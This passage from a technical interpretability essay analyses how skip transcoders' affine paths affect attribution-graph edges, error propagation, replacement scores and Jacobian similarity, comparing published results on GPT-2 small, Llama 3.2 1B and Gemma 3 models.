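and the edge from any latent $s$ below is $z_s\,(d_s \cdot g)$. In the example, $g$ starts at $(0,1)$, becomes $(0.5, 1)$ after one layer and $(1.1, 1)$ after two. The dot products with $(1,0)$ are 0, 0.5 and 1.1, as before. The same pass also gives the edges from every other latent, from the input tokens and from the error nodes. The affine path costs one extra multiplication by $W_{\text{skip}}$ for each layer and token.

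This works because researchers stop the gradient at every nonlinear operation. Each latent's activation is a constant in the backward pass, so a direct edge excludes any influence that passes through an intermediate latent.

### Expanding the product into paths

With two intermediate layers, and normalization left out of the notation, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(I + W_2)(I + W_1) = I + W_1 + W_2 + W_2W_1$$

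Each path through the two layers contributes one term. In the example, the path that bypasses both matrices contributes 0, the two paths through only one matrix contribute 0.5 each, and the path through both contributes 0.1, for a total of 1.1.

With $n$ intermediate layers, the signal can go through or around each layer's matrix independently, so there are $2^n$ paths. Pythia 160M has 12 layers, 10 of them between the first and last, which gives 1,024 paths. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, which gives 16,777,216. The backward pass sums all the paths without listing them, so the edge weight can still be computed, but having so many paths makes it harder to explain.

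Even when the matrices are small, the paths through them can together be as strong as the direct path. Suppose each of ten matrices shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length. A path through one matrix then has at most a tenth of the direct path's maximum strength, but the ten such paths together could equal that maximum. The 45 paths through two matrices could add nearly half that amount. The actual total depends on whether the paths' contributions point the same way.

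We also can't divide an edge's weight neatly among the layers. In the example, removing the first matrix lowers the edge weight from 1.1 to 0.5, a drop of 0.6. Removing only the second also lowers it by 0.6. The two drops add up to 1.2, more than the whole edge weight, because both include the path that passes through both matrices.

The sum over paths also weakens one advantage of transcoders. For two latents at the same token, the connection weight that Dunefsky and colleagues used varies between inputs only by a single positive normalization factor, so its sign never changes.

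With skip transcoders this is still true of each path, but not of their sum. Each matrix on a path introduces its own layer's normalization factor, so different paths scale differently from one prompt to the next. Suppose the direct path contributes $-0.3$ per unit of activation and a path through one matrix contributes $0.5$, giving an edge weight of $0.2$. On a prompt where the residual stream before that matrix has twice the root mean square, the second contribution halves to $0.25$ and the edge weight becomes $-0.05$. One latent may therefore excite another on some prompts and inhibit it on others. A researcher would have to report the range of weights over many prompts, or give the paths separately.

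### Effective decoders

The same product can be read from the source's side. Latent $s$ writes $d_s$ at its own layer. The affine path at the next layer takes this in and adds $W^{(a+1)}N^{(a+1)}d_s$, the path after that takes in both, and so on. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint study by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, call these additions the latent's "effective decoders" at later layers. For layer $m$ the effective decoder is

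$$d_s^{(a\to m)} = W^{(m)}N^{(m)}\Big(d_s + \sum_{a<j<m} d_s^{(a\to j)}\Big)$$

In the example, the latent with decoder $(1,0)$ has effective decoders $(0.2, 0.5)$ and $(0.24, 0.6)$ at the next two layers. Adding all three vectors gives $(1.44, 1.1)$, which matches the product.

A stack of skip transcoders therefore behaves partly like a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents write to later layers by design, though each transcoder in the stack trains on a single layer. The joint study by Lindsey and colleagues explored this because CLTs are resource-intensive. For Gemma 3 1B with 16,384 latents per layer, a CLT needs 351 decoder matrices with about 6.6 billion weights. Twenty-six skip transcoders of the same width have 491 million decoder weights and 35 million weights in their affine paths, together less than a twelfth as many.

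The study also mentions the hypothesis that cross-layer connections help because part of what an MLP layer does is linear and the connections carry signals through that part. If that fully explained the benefit, effective decoders should be a good substitute for the learned decoders in a CLT. But they are much more constrained, because a CLT learns a separate decoder vector for each latent at every later layer, while effective decoders all come from the same few matrices. Two latents at the same layer and token with the same decoder vector must therefore have the same effective decoders. In a CLT, a citation latent could promote surnames three layers later while another latent that initially writes in the same direction has no such later effect. A stack of skip transcoders can make that distinction only by activating another latent in between.

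Effective decoders also vary with the prompt, because they contain normalization factors, whereas a CLT's decoder vectors are fixed after training.

In the Gemma Scope 2 CLTs that have affine paths, each latent writes learned vectors at several layers, and each vector then passes through the affine paths of the layers above. In the edge formula, a sum over the layers the latent writes to replaces $d_s$, with a product of matrices for each layer. At layer 10, for example, the latent's learned decoder vector may partly cancel what the affine path produces from the latent's output at earlier layers, so the latent's effect at that layer is the sum of the two.

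### What attention adds

Attention heads connect latents at different tokens. Once researchers freeze the attention pattern, a head is also linear. It multiplies the vectors at earlier tokens by a fixed matrix, the OV matrix, weights them by how much attention each token gets, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The same backward pass therefore also computes the edges that run through heads.

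In GPT-2, each layer runs attention before the MLP. A signal that crosses $n$ intermediate MLP layers can take or bypass the affine path at each one, so the affine paths multiply the number of routes by $2^n$, regardless of the number of heads or which tokens the signal passes through. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so within one layer a signal can go through a head or the affine path, but not one after the other.

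In the citation example, a surname latent contributes to the citation latent two tokens later. The affine path may transform the surname latent's signal at the surname, before an attention head moves it, or at the semicolon, afterwards. These usually give different results because matrix products depend on order. The latent's decoder vector may even have no effect through a head until the affine path has transformed it. An edge between tokens can then exist because of an MLP layer's affine path at the earlier token, even though no latent from that layer appears in the graph.

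Freezing the attention pattern leaves out why a head attends where it does. QK attribution, described in a follow-up paper in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, addresses this by writing a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of latents, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. With skip transcoders, the term for each pair would have to use the effective decoders of both latents, because the affine paths alter the inputs from which the head computes its score.

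### Reconstruction errors on the same route

The reconstruction error $\varepsilon = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - f(x)$ behind each error node enters the residual stream at the same place as the decoder vectors of its layer and meets the same matrices afterwards:

$$A_{\varepsilon\to t} = e_t^\top N^{(b)} \big(I + W^{(b-1)}N^{(b-1)}\big)\cdots\big(I + W^{(a+1)}N^{(a+1)}\big)\,\varepsilon$$

If an error of $(0.2, 0)$ replaces the latent in the example, it has no direct effect on $t$, but it contributes 0.22 through two intermediate layers. The affine path cannot separate the correct part of its input from the errors, because its input is a single vector that contains both.

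Lindsey and colleagues suspect this happens in practice, and that skip connections carry errors forward from earlier layers and amplify their effect. The derivation confirms that errors carry forward, but whether they grow depends on the matrices. The matrix in the example enlarges them, while one that shrinks every direction by a third would leave about 30% of an error after three layers. Skip transcoders also tend to have smaller errors, so the net effect on a graph could be good or bad.

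### Three ways for a tool to treat the path

So far the gradient has gone straight through the affine path. A tool could instead stop the gradient there and give the path's output its own node, or it could treat that output as part of the error.

The methods can be compared using one intermediate layer with the same $W_{\text{skip}}$. Latent $s$ writes $(1,0)$, and the reconstruction error at its layer is $(0.2, 0)$. Nothing else is in the residual stream, so the affine path of the intermediate layer receives $(1.2, 0)$ and outputs $(0.24, 0.6)$. The intermediate layer has no active latents, no bias, and an error of $(0, 0.05)$. The value of $t$ before its activation function is then $0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65$, which each method divides differently.

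| Treatment of the path | From $s$ | From the earlier error | From a path node | From the intermediate layer's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flows through | 0.5 | 0.1 | no such node | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Path has its own node | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Path counts as error | 0 | 0 | no such node | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If the gradient flows through the affine paths, an edge measures the full linear effect of one latent on another, including any linear contribution from the MLP layers in between. The graph stays connected, and every edge joins two labelled nodes. But the edge weights now include the effects of unlabelled matrices that the graph doesn't show. A reader can find a weight of 0.5 between two latents whose vectors have nothing in common, with no sign that another layer is responsible. A tool could reduce this problem by showing both the weight of each edge without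 the affine paths and the amount they add.

This treatment also explains how a transcoder can improve on FVU but not on replacement score. The whole 0.6 counts as explained in the intermediate transcoder's FVU, because the affine path reproduced it, but in the graph 0.1 of it traces back to an earlier error. Lindsey and colleagues make this point about replacement scores, which count only the part of the skip term that comes from earlier latents.

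If the path has its own node, an edge between latents has the same meaning as with plain transcoders, and the graph shows how much each affine path contributes to the target's value. But contributions can't be traced back past the path node unless it has incoming edges, and these are hard to define. A latent node represents a single number, so each edge into or out of it can have a single weight. A path node represents a whole vector, and how much $s$ contributes to it depends on which part of the vector the later latent uses, so no single weight describes the edge from $s$ to the node. Token and error nodes are also vectors, but they have no incoming edges. Defining incoming edges for the path would require splitting it into separate directions, each with its own node, and then finding labels for those.

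Counting the affine path as error is the strictest method. The graph then includes only the latents' contribution as explained, so a large unlabelled matrix cannot make an explanation look more complete than it is. But this method also lumps the path's output, which is a known function of the input, with the real error, which is not. If $W_{\text{skip}}$ produces most of a layer's output, the error nodes will dominate the graph even though the transcoder reproduces the layer well.

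When the gradient is sent through the skip path, a direct edge does not establish that the layer in between acted linearly, because $W_{\text{skip}}$ is not uniquely determined. For example, a layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ can be replaced exactly by a transcoder with a latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and a skip weight of zero, or by one with a latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and a skip weight of one. Suppose an earlier latent makes $x$ positive, and the next layer uses only this layer's output. The first transcoder gives a graph with a latent between the earlier latent and the next layer, while the second transcoder's latent is inactive, so its graph has one direct edge. The total effect is the same in both graphs.

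A safer quantity is the sum of the direct edge and all the routes through one latent of the intermediate layer. With one intermediate layer and ReLU latents, this sum is

$$z_s\,e_t^\top N^{(b)}\big(I + J_f(x)\,N^{(m)}\big)\,d_s$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the skip transcoder. It is the same for all transcoders that compute the same function. Even so, it describes the replacement and not the original model, whose response depends on the Jacobian of the MLP layer at that token.

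### What the software does

Whether a circuit is traced through the affine path depends on where the program stops the gradient. *DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in an image-generation model, treats all transcoder outputs as constants in the backward pass, so gradients flow only through residual connections and frozen attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, treats the latents' activations as constants instead. The two rules give identical edges for plain transcoders but would give different ones for a skip transcoder, because the affine path's output is part of the transcoder's output but doesn't depend on the latents' activations. Gradients would therefore flow through the affine path under the second rule but not the first.

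The published descriptions of circuit-tracer do not make clear which rule it applies. Hanna and colleagues write that the backward pass stops gradients at the nonlinearities and at "prior MLP outputs". Read literally, this blocks the affine path, but they were describing the general method and do not mention skip matrices. They say that users can add their own transcoders with a configuration file that specifies where the transcoder takes its input and adds its output.

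The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, which comes from a fork of the project, does not mention skip connections either. This omission matters to users because the page lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. One example loads a Gemma Scope 2 set identified only by width and L0, although that release includes each configuration with and without the affine path.

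Circuit-tracer, or a version of it, probably lets the gradient flow through the affine path, though the best evidence is indirect. If the replacement scores in the joint study count the part of the skip term that comes from earlier latents, then the attribution behind them must have gone through that path, and all four people who wrote the circuit-tracer paper worked on that study. Lindsey and colleagues say only that Attribute, EleutherAI's separate library, supports CLTs, so its treatment of $W_{\text{skip}}$ is unclear. EleutherAI researchers also worked on the joint study, but that is weak evidence about the library's code.

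Two checks on a working installation can show how a program treats the affine path. The first is to add up all the edges into a latent, together with the constant bias terms, and compare the total with the latent's value before its activation function. If the program stops the gradient at the affine path and also leaves the path's output out of the error, the total will be too low (0.05 instead of 0.65 in the example). A correct total is consistent with all three treatments in the table. The second check distinguishes them by slightly raising the activation of one early latent while the affine paths recompute their outputs and all other latents, errors, attention patterns and normalization factors are held fixed. If the change in a later latent matches the edge between the two, including for pairs with several layers in between, the gradient flows through the path.

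## Whether circuits and whole replacement models improve

The affine path lowers the reconstruction error of a single MLP layer. Circuit tracing replaces all the MLP layers at once, and published results for that are mixed. In the August 2025 joint study, skip transcoders mostly did worse than plain ones on GPT-2 small but did somewhat better on a Llama model. The Gemma Scope 2 paper reports an improvement, but with a different measure and on one prompt.

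### Replacement scores on GPT-2 small and Llama

Lindsey and colleagues trained plain transcoders, skip transcoders and CLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens for each. To keep the number of parameters roughly equal, they gave the plain and skip transcoders 131,072 latents per layer and the CLTs 32,768. They built attribution graphs for 260 curated prompts. In GPT-2, the first token of any text has an unusually large activation vector, which distorts the scores. They therefore put an end-of-text token in front of each prompt and left that token out of the attribution.

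Their main measure was the replacement score. To compute it, they took the absolute value of every edge in the graph and scaled the edges into each node to sum to one. They then traced influence backwards from the output in those proportions until it reached input tokens or error nodes, which represent what the transcoders failed to reproduce. The score is the share of influence that ends at input tokens, so a score of 0.7 means that the other 30% ends at error nodes.

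At the same L0, the skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than the plain ones, but their replacement scores were generally lower too, except at very high sparsity, where only a few latents are active on each token. Lindsey and colleagues show this in a plot and don't state the size of the gap. In their list of findings, they say more mildly that skip transcoders did not "significantly outperform" plain ones.

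The exception probably matters little in practice. Researchers usually prune a graph before reading it, and Lindsey and colleagues found that training with heavy sparsity and not pruning gives worse graphs than training with moderate sparsity and then pruning somewhat. They recommend training with five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have. Someone who wants ten latents per token would therefore train with an L0 of 50 to 100, which moves away from the very sparse range where the path helped.

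On Llama 3.2 1B the linear path gave a net advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs gave. On both this model and GPT-2 small, skip transcoders have the lower replacement score at a given reconstruction error, so reducing the error through the path improves the score less than the same reduction from better latents. The path reduced the error enough to make up for this on Llama, but mostly did not on GPT-2 small.

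On GPT-2 small, the path did help incremental CLTs, which save memory by sharing weights. Each latent in an incremental CLT has an encoder and a decoder at every layer, and its activity at a layer is the sum of the contributions from the encoders up to that layer. Incremental CLTs without affine paths did about as well as plain transcoders with the same number of parameters, and adding the paths brought them to about the level of ordinary CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating this result and offer no explanation. It suggests that the lower scores of skip transcoders on GPT-2 small depend on the latents used with the path, and not only on the model.

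### How errors could lower the score

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the scores are lower because the path carries errors forward from earlier layers. That part of the path's output does not raise the replacement score, so the score can improve less than FVU does.

That doesn't yet explain how a skip transcoder's score can fall below a plain transcoder's. Suppose an earlier error affects a later latent $t$ through the MLP layer in between, and a plain transcoder at that layer doesn't reproduce the effect. The effect then appears in the graph as an edge from that layer's error node. If an affine path reproduces the effect exactly, the edge starts from the earlier error node instead. The influence comes from an error node in both cases, so the score stays the same.

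The score suffers when the path responds to the error differently from the original layer. Let $R$ be the effect that the earlier error really has on $t$ through the layer, and $w$ the effect that the path passes on. The layer's error node has to supply the difference, $R - w$, and since the score uses absolute values, the two error edges together weigh

$$|w| + |R - w| \;\ge\; |R|$$

For example, the original layer might not respond to the earlier error, so that $R = 0$, while the path passes on 0.5. The layer's error node then contributes $-0.5$ to cancel it. The value of $t$ is correct, but the graph has two edges from error nodes with a combined absolute weight of 1, whereas a plain transcoder would have none.

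By the same arithmetic, the skip path can improve the score for signals from earlier latents. A plain transcoder that misses such a signal leaves $|R|$ in the error node. With the path, $|w|$ counts as explained and only $|R - w|$ as error, which is a large gain if $w$ is close to $R$. The net effect on the score therefore depends on how well one fixed matrix approximates the layer's response to each kind of input. Least squares fits $W_{\text{skip}}$ to the input as a whole, so the fit may be poor in the directions where earlier transcoders made their errors.

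This argument follows from how the score works, and Lindsey and colleagues did not test it or their own hypothesis. The argument also suggests a second possible cause, that the score depends on how training happens to divide a function between the path and the latents.

Suppose a layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and a later latent $t$ receives the layer's output plus 3 directly from an input token. A second input token contributes $-2$ to $x$ and an earlier error contributes 1, so $x = -1$ and the layer outputs zero. In a transcoder without a linear path, whose latent is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, that latent is inactive. All of $t$ then traces back to the first token, so the score is 1.

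A transcoder with the latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and a skip weight of one computes the same function. Its skip path passes on $-2$ from the second token and 1 from the error, and its latent adds 1, which cancels their sum. The edges into $t$ now have absolute weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1. One seventh of the influence goes directly to the error node. Another seventh goes to the latent, and a third of that also reaches the error node. The score therefore drops to $17/21$, or about 0.81, even though FVU is zero for both transcoders.

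Part of the gap between plain and skip transcoders could therefore come from large contributions that cancel each other. Nobody seems to have measured how much they cancel in trained skip transcoders.

### Influence curves in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues measured how concentrated influence is in an attribution graph. They ranked the latents by their influence on the output and counted how many together account for a given share of the total. A graph in which 50 latents account for 80% of the influence is easier to read than one in which 200 do.

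They plotted these curves for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete an acronym. CLTs needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders, and both designs needed fewer with affine paths than without. McDougall and colleagues say that their graphs generally confirm the advantage of CLTs, but this prompt is the only one they present for affine paths. They don't report L0 or replacement scores for the transcoders in the plot.

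They expect the linear path to give "cleaner attributions", since the latents no longer have to carry existing signals forward. If they are right, the shorter list of latents describes the model more accurately.

However, a list of latents would also get shorter if computation moved into a path that has no node in the graph. Suppose an early latent affects the output through a late one, and three MLP layers in between rotate its signal. Plain transcoders might use one latent in each of these layers, which makes a chain of five latents. If all the influence passes through every link, the five have equal influence, and it takes four to reach 80% of the total. If affine paths perform the rotations instead, only the first and last latents remain and the count drops to two, but the graph doesn't show the three matrices that rotate the signal.

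The short graph is better if the original layers apply the same rotation to all text, because three labelled latents would have made one simple operation look like three separate decisions. If the layers apply the rotation only under certain conditions, the short graph leaves those conditions out, and the difference between the fixed rotation and the layer's actual output goes to the error nodes, which a count of latents doesn't include. This is an inference from how the graphs are built, and the published curves can't show which case applies.

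The result for CLTs is harder to explain by the removal of such chains, because a CLT latent can already write to every later layer and so relies less on other latents to carry its signal forward. But a latent's learned decoders carry only its own signal. An affine path also acts on what the input tokens and attention heads have added to the residual stream, and a CLT without affine paths needs latents to do this.

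An influence curve measures how few latents carry the influence that runs through latents, while a replacement score measures how much influence error nodes account for. The same graph can easily do well on the first and badly on the second, for example if it has ten strong latents and large errors. The Gemma and GPT-2 small results are therefore compatible even if the models don't differ.

### Predictions of a whole replacement model

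Both measures so far apply to graphs that add back the transcoders' errors. A stricter test leaves the errors out and measures the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's.

Lindsey and colleagues report this divergence for one set of skip transcoders on GPT-2 small, but not for plain transcoders. Fine-tuning on the divergence itself reduced it from 0.33 to 0.20, while the average FVU hardly changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. The replacement model made better predictions after fine-tuning, but its graphs became slightly less complete, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

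The closest thing to a comparison with and without the path is the experiment on pruned neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published in October 2026. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who had both worked on the joint study, kept between 32 and 128 neurons per layer on each token. Gemma 3 applies a further normalization step after its MLP layers, which probably explains why the raw output of these neurons was worse than predicting a constant, with an FVU above one. They then trained three kinds of correction on top of the pruned output $y$:

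$$W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b, \qquad W_{\text{recon}}\,y + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b,$$

and a version of the second with an extra learned term for each active neuron.

$W_{\text{recon}}$ alone gave better predictions than transcoders. $W_{\text{skip}}$ and the terms for individual neurons improved only the FVU. According to the main text, the added terms close some of the gap in FVU between neurons and transcoders. But in an appendix that covers more models, transcoders fall between the versions with and without $W_{\text{skip}}$, which would mean that the skip version reconstructs the layers better than transcoders.

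Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Their comparison between neurons and transcoders isn't quite fair, because they trained the corrections partly on the KL divergence, while most of the transcoders had no such training. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison between corrections with and without $W_{\text{skip}}$, which were trained the same way. The skip matrix therefore received gradients that would have made it improve predictions if that had been easy.

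That makes it fairly good evidence that the linear signal missing from the top neurons is unimportant for predictions, but weaker evidence about skip transcoders. On single layers of Pythia 160M, adding a linear path to a transcoder improved the model's predictions by a wide margin. A transcoder with 32 active latents may lose linear information that 32 neurons and a trained linear map keep, in which case a linear path has more to restore. The improvement on single layers might also disappear once every layer has a transcoder and errors accumulate.

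Neurons are a second case in which methods rank differently by their predictions than by their graphs. On 30 prompts, graphs made from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders at an L0 of 10 to 100, even though the neurons gave better predictions. The neuron graphs did not score lower than graphs from the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained. So a skip transcoder with a poor replacement score could still give a replacement model that predicts well, and one with a good score could give a model that predicts poorly.

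### Jacobian alignment and the missing matrix

A replacement model can match the original's outputs without responding in the same way to small changes in its inputs. This matters for circuits because an edge in an attribution graph is meant to show how one part of the model affects another. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests whether a transcoder responds like the original layer by measuring the cosine similarity between their Jacobians.

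For Gemma 3 4B the similarity was about 0.3. Values for layer 22, with the FVU and KL divergence of the same transcoders, were:

| Transcoder | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |
| Gemma Scope 2, low L0 | 0.156 | 4.59 | 0.202 |
| Gemma Scope 2, high L0 | 0.106 | 1.23 | 0.296 |

The FVU values for the two families aren't strictly comparable, since the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders predict the MLP output after the extra normalization step. Within each family, increasing the number of active latents improves all three measures. Across families, the transcoder with the second-lowest FVU has by far the worst KL divergence and the lowest Jacobian similarity.

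Almost all the similarity came from latents whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single neuron. These latents alone scored the same 0.3, and the rest scored about 0.05. In late layers, pruned neurons with no correction scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoders.

The value of 0.3 can't be taken as a result about skip transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski give a transcoder's Jacobian as $\sum_{i \in A} d_i e_i^\top$, a sum over active latents with no term for $W_{\text{skip}}$. This formula is correct for a plain transcoder, but for a skip transcoder it would leave out the linear path's contribution.

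The paper doesn't state whether the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders it used had the linear path. It identifies them only by model, width and L0, and the versions with and without the path share these. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists a set for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B whose file name ends in "l0_small_affine", so the label "L0-small" fits both versions. The paper uses the term "skip transcoder" only for two other releases, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which it used for sparse probing. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had no linear path.

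A linear path could raise the similarity considerably. A layer's Jacobian is the sum of a constant part $M$, its average over tokens, and a part that varies from token to token. If $M$ accounts for a share $s$ of the Jacobian's average squared size, the similarity between $M$ and the Jacobian on a typical token is about $\sqrt{s}$. Even a 9% share would give a similarity of about 0.3, as much as all the latents of a plain transcoder achieve together.

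There is some reason to expect a constant part in Gemma's gated layers. With $g = W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $u = W_{\text{up}}x$, their Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(g) \odot u)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \mathrm{diag}(\sigma(g))\,W_{\text{up}}\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is here the nonlinear function of the gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when a neuron is strongly active, $u$ is positive about as often as negative. The first term should then largely average out. In the second, $\sigma(g)$ is positive whenever the gate is open, so something should remain. This is only a rough argument, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ would have to come close to $M$ for the path to benefit, which least squares guarantees only for Gaussian inputs. The calculation would be easy to do with the released transcoders.

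The same paper also questions whether CLTs are the right standard for skip transcoders. In two open CLTs, latents that wrote more strongly to later layers tended to be less similar to any neuron, with correlations between $-0.59$ and $-0.93$ depending on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect what the original model does. If they are right, a CLT's replacement score is high partly because of connections that the model lacks, and a skip transcoder's lower score is less of a drawback than it seems.

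### Reconciling the results

The studies measured different things, which could explain most of the conflict. In the same model, an affine path can reduce squared error, shorten the list of influential latents, leave error nodes with more influence and make no difference to the model's predictions.

The models and training also differ. The path improved the graphs on Llama and Gemma, which have gated MLP layers, but not on GPT-2 small, which has ungated ones. This pattern comes from three models and is contrary to what linearity alone would suggest. In Balogh's tests, the larger GPT-2 models lost little when a linear map replaced one of their MLP layers, so a linear path should suit GPT-2 well.

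Training length is another possible explanation. Lindsey and colleagues used 100 million tokens. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used 205 million tokens in the first 50,000 steps alone, at 4,096 tokens per step, while they raised the sparsity penalty. The latents probably take longer to train than the affine path, so short training might leave skip transcoders with a well-fitted path but poor latents. This would reduce FVU more than it improves the graph. The penalty on frequently active latents may also have exaggerated the benefit of the path in Gemma Scope 2.

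Much of the experiment that would decide between these explanations could use the matching pairs of transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, without new training. Some pairs come with several random seeds, which would help separate real differences from noise. The experiment would build graphs for a few hundred prompts with each version, then compare replacement scores and influence curves. The graphs have improved if the skip path shortens the list of latents while the replacement score stays level or rises. If the score falls as the list gets shorter, part of the computation has moved to where the graphs don't show it. Running each replacement model without its error terms would add the missing comparison of KL divergence.

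A mixed set of transcoders could test whether the affine paths lower the replacement score by passing on errors from earlier transcoders. If so, using a skip transcoder in the first layer and plain ones everywhere else should not lower the score, because the first layer has no earlier transcoder errors to pass on. Adding paths to later layers one at a time should then start to lower it. If the first path already lowers the score, the cause is more likely to be cancellation between the path and the latents.

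Even a higher replacement score would not show that the circuits are more accurate, because the score does not measure how well individual edges match the original model. To test that, one could change the activity along a latent's direction in the original model, measure how much later latents change, and see which version's edges predict those changes better. None of the three studies made this comparison between transcoders with and without the linear path.

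## What the affine path leaves unexplained, and how to examine it

Every latent in a transcoder has a condition under which it fires and a fixed vector that it adds to the output, and a person can try to label both. The affine path has neither a condition nor a fixed vector, because it adds $W_{\text{skip}}x$ on every token, and that vector depends on the whole input. The path's output at a particular token can therefore be explained only by giving the whole input $x$.

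### Copying, amplifying, rotating and cancelling

In this example, an early latent fires on surnames, with activation 2 and decoder vector $(1,0)$. Two later latents come after the next MLP layer, a "person" latent with encoder vector $(1,0)$ and a "citation" latent with encoder vector $(0,1)$. That layer has no active latents, and the example ignores normalization. The table shows how four skip matrices in that layer affect the surname signal.

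| Operation | $W_{\text{skip}}$ | Signal after the layer | Input to "person" | Input to "citation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 0 |
| Copy | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(2, 2)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Amplify | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(3, 0)$ | 3 | 0 |
| Rotate | $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(0, 2)$ | 0 | 2 |
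| Cancel | $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |

If the gradient flows through the path, the last two columns are also the edge weights in the attribution graph.

With the copying matrix, the MLP layer between the surname latent and the citation latent connects them. The graph shows only an edge of 2 from the surname latent to the citation latent, so a reader would conclude that the first promotes the second directly. The layer makes the same connection for every surname, including those on a birth certificate, where something else has to keep the citation latent inactive.

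Amplification is easier to overlook because it changes only the weight of the edge to the person latent, which would exist without the affine path. But if the person latent fires only when its input is above 2.5, it would not fire without the path. Rotation changes the direction of the surname signal and moves the edge from the person latent to the citation latent.

With an affine path, contributions that cancel leave no edge in the graph. A plain transcoder's graph would show an edge of 2 from the surname latent to the person latent and an edge of $-2$ from a latent or an error node in the next layer, so a reader could investigate what the second edge was for. With the affine path, the two have already summed to zero. Attribution graphs are weak at explaining suppression even without an affine path. The joint study by Lindsey and colleagues lists among its open problems how to find the suppressive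 edges that mattered, since a graph explains why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another.

### Compared with an error node

Like the skip path's output, an error node is a vector without a label, but it has no known formula. Finding the error at a token requires running the original MLP layer there and subtracting the transcoder's output. Because $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a fixed matrix, we can compute its response to any input, including inputs that never occurred.

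This matters when a researcher changes an activation. Suppose the original layer copies the surname signal as in the table, and the researcher raises the surname latent's activation from 2 to 4. A skip transcoder with the copying matrix predicts that the input to the citation latent also rises from 2 to 4. If a plain transcoder failed to learn the copying, an error node supplies the 2 on the original prompt. The graph treats that error as a constant, so it wrongly predicts that the input stays at 2.

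However, the formula describes the transcoder, and the original layer may respond differently. An error node is at least a visible warning, since it appears in the graph with its full weight and lowers the transcoder's replacement score. But an edge through $W_{\text{skip}}$ looks just like an edge along the residual stream.

Whether a researcher would prefer an error term or a known matrix depends on how bad the errors are. In discussing the method's limits, Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes are often "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits. Replacing some of that error with a known matrix would be progress, provided researchers examine the matrix.

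### The case for a matrix

McDougall and colleagues think the matrix reduces the error and also describes more faithfully the features that a layer merely carries along. It leaves the decoder free to represent "genuinely new or nonlinear structure".

For example, suppose a model represents the last digit $n$ of a number as a point on a circle, $(\cos 36°n, \sin 36°n)$, and one layer always adds 3. Adding 3 rotates the point by 108 degrees, so a single matrix, the rotation minus the identity, gives the layer's update for all ten digits. A plain transcoder might instead learn ten latents, with labels such as "4 becomes 7" and "5 becomes 8". Each label would be correct, but the set of labels would not show that the layer performs one operation.

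Transcoders seem to break up structure in this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, with addition as their example. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the attribution graphs show a lookup table, with a latent for each combination of inputs.

Labelled latents may also be an unreliable standard for judging the matrix. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in random seed, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as shared if the other run had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched it with a cosine above 0.7. At 32,000 latents, about 9,800 were shared, accounting for 30% of all activations. At a million latents, 22,000 were shared, accounting for 14%. Most of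 the latents a reader would see in a graph therefore had no close counterpart in the other run, however good their labels. Many latents that did not match a neuron had also stayed close to their random starting direction.

If $W_{\text{skip}}$ were much the same in every run, there would be some reason to consider it the more reliable part of the transcoder. But it might vary, because its value depends on how much of the linear computation the latents do. Nobody seems to have compared it across seeds, though the comparison would take little work because Gemma Scope 2 includes several seeds for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers.

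The Gemma Scope 2 paper does not examine the $W_{\text{skip}}$ matrices themselves. Its evidence consists of curves for FVU and influence, which would improve whether $W_{\text{skip}}$ rotated old features or wrote them into new directions. Rotation would be carry-through in the sense of McDougall and colleagues, while writing into new directions would be a computation that the graph does not show.

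### How much the path contributes

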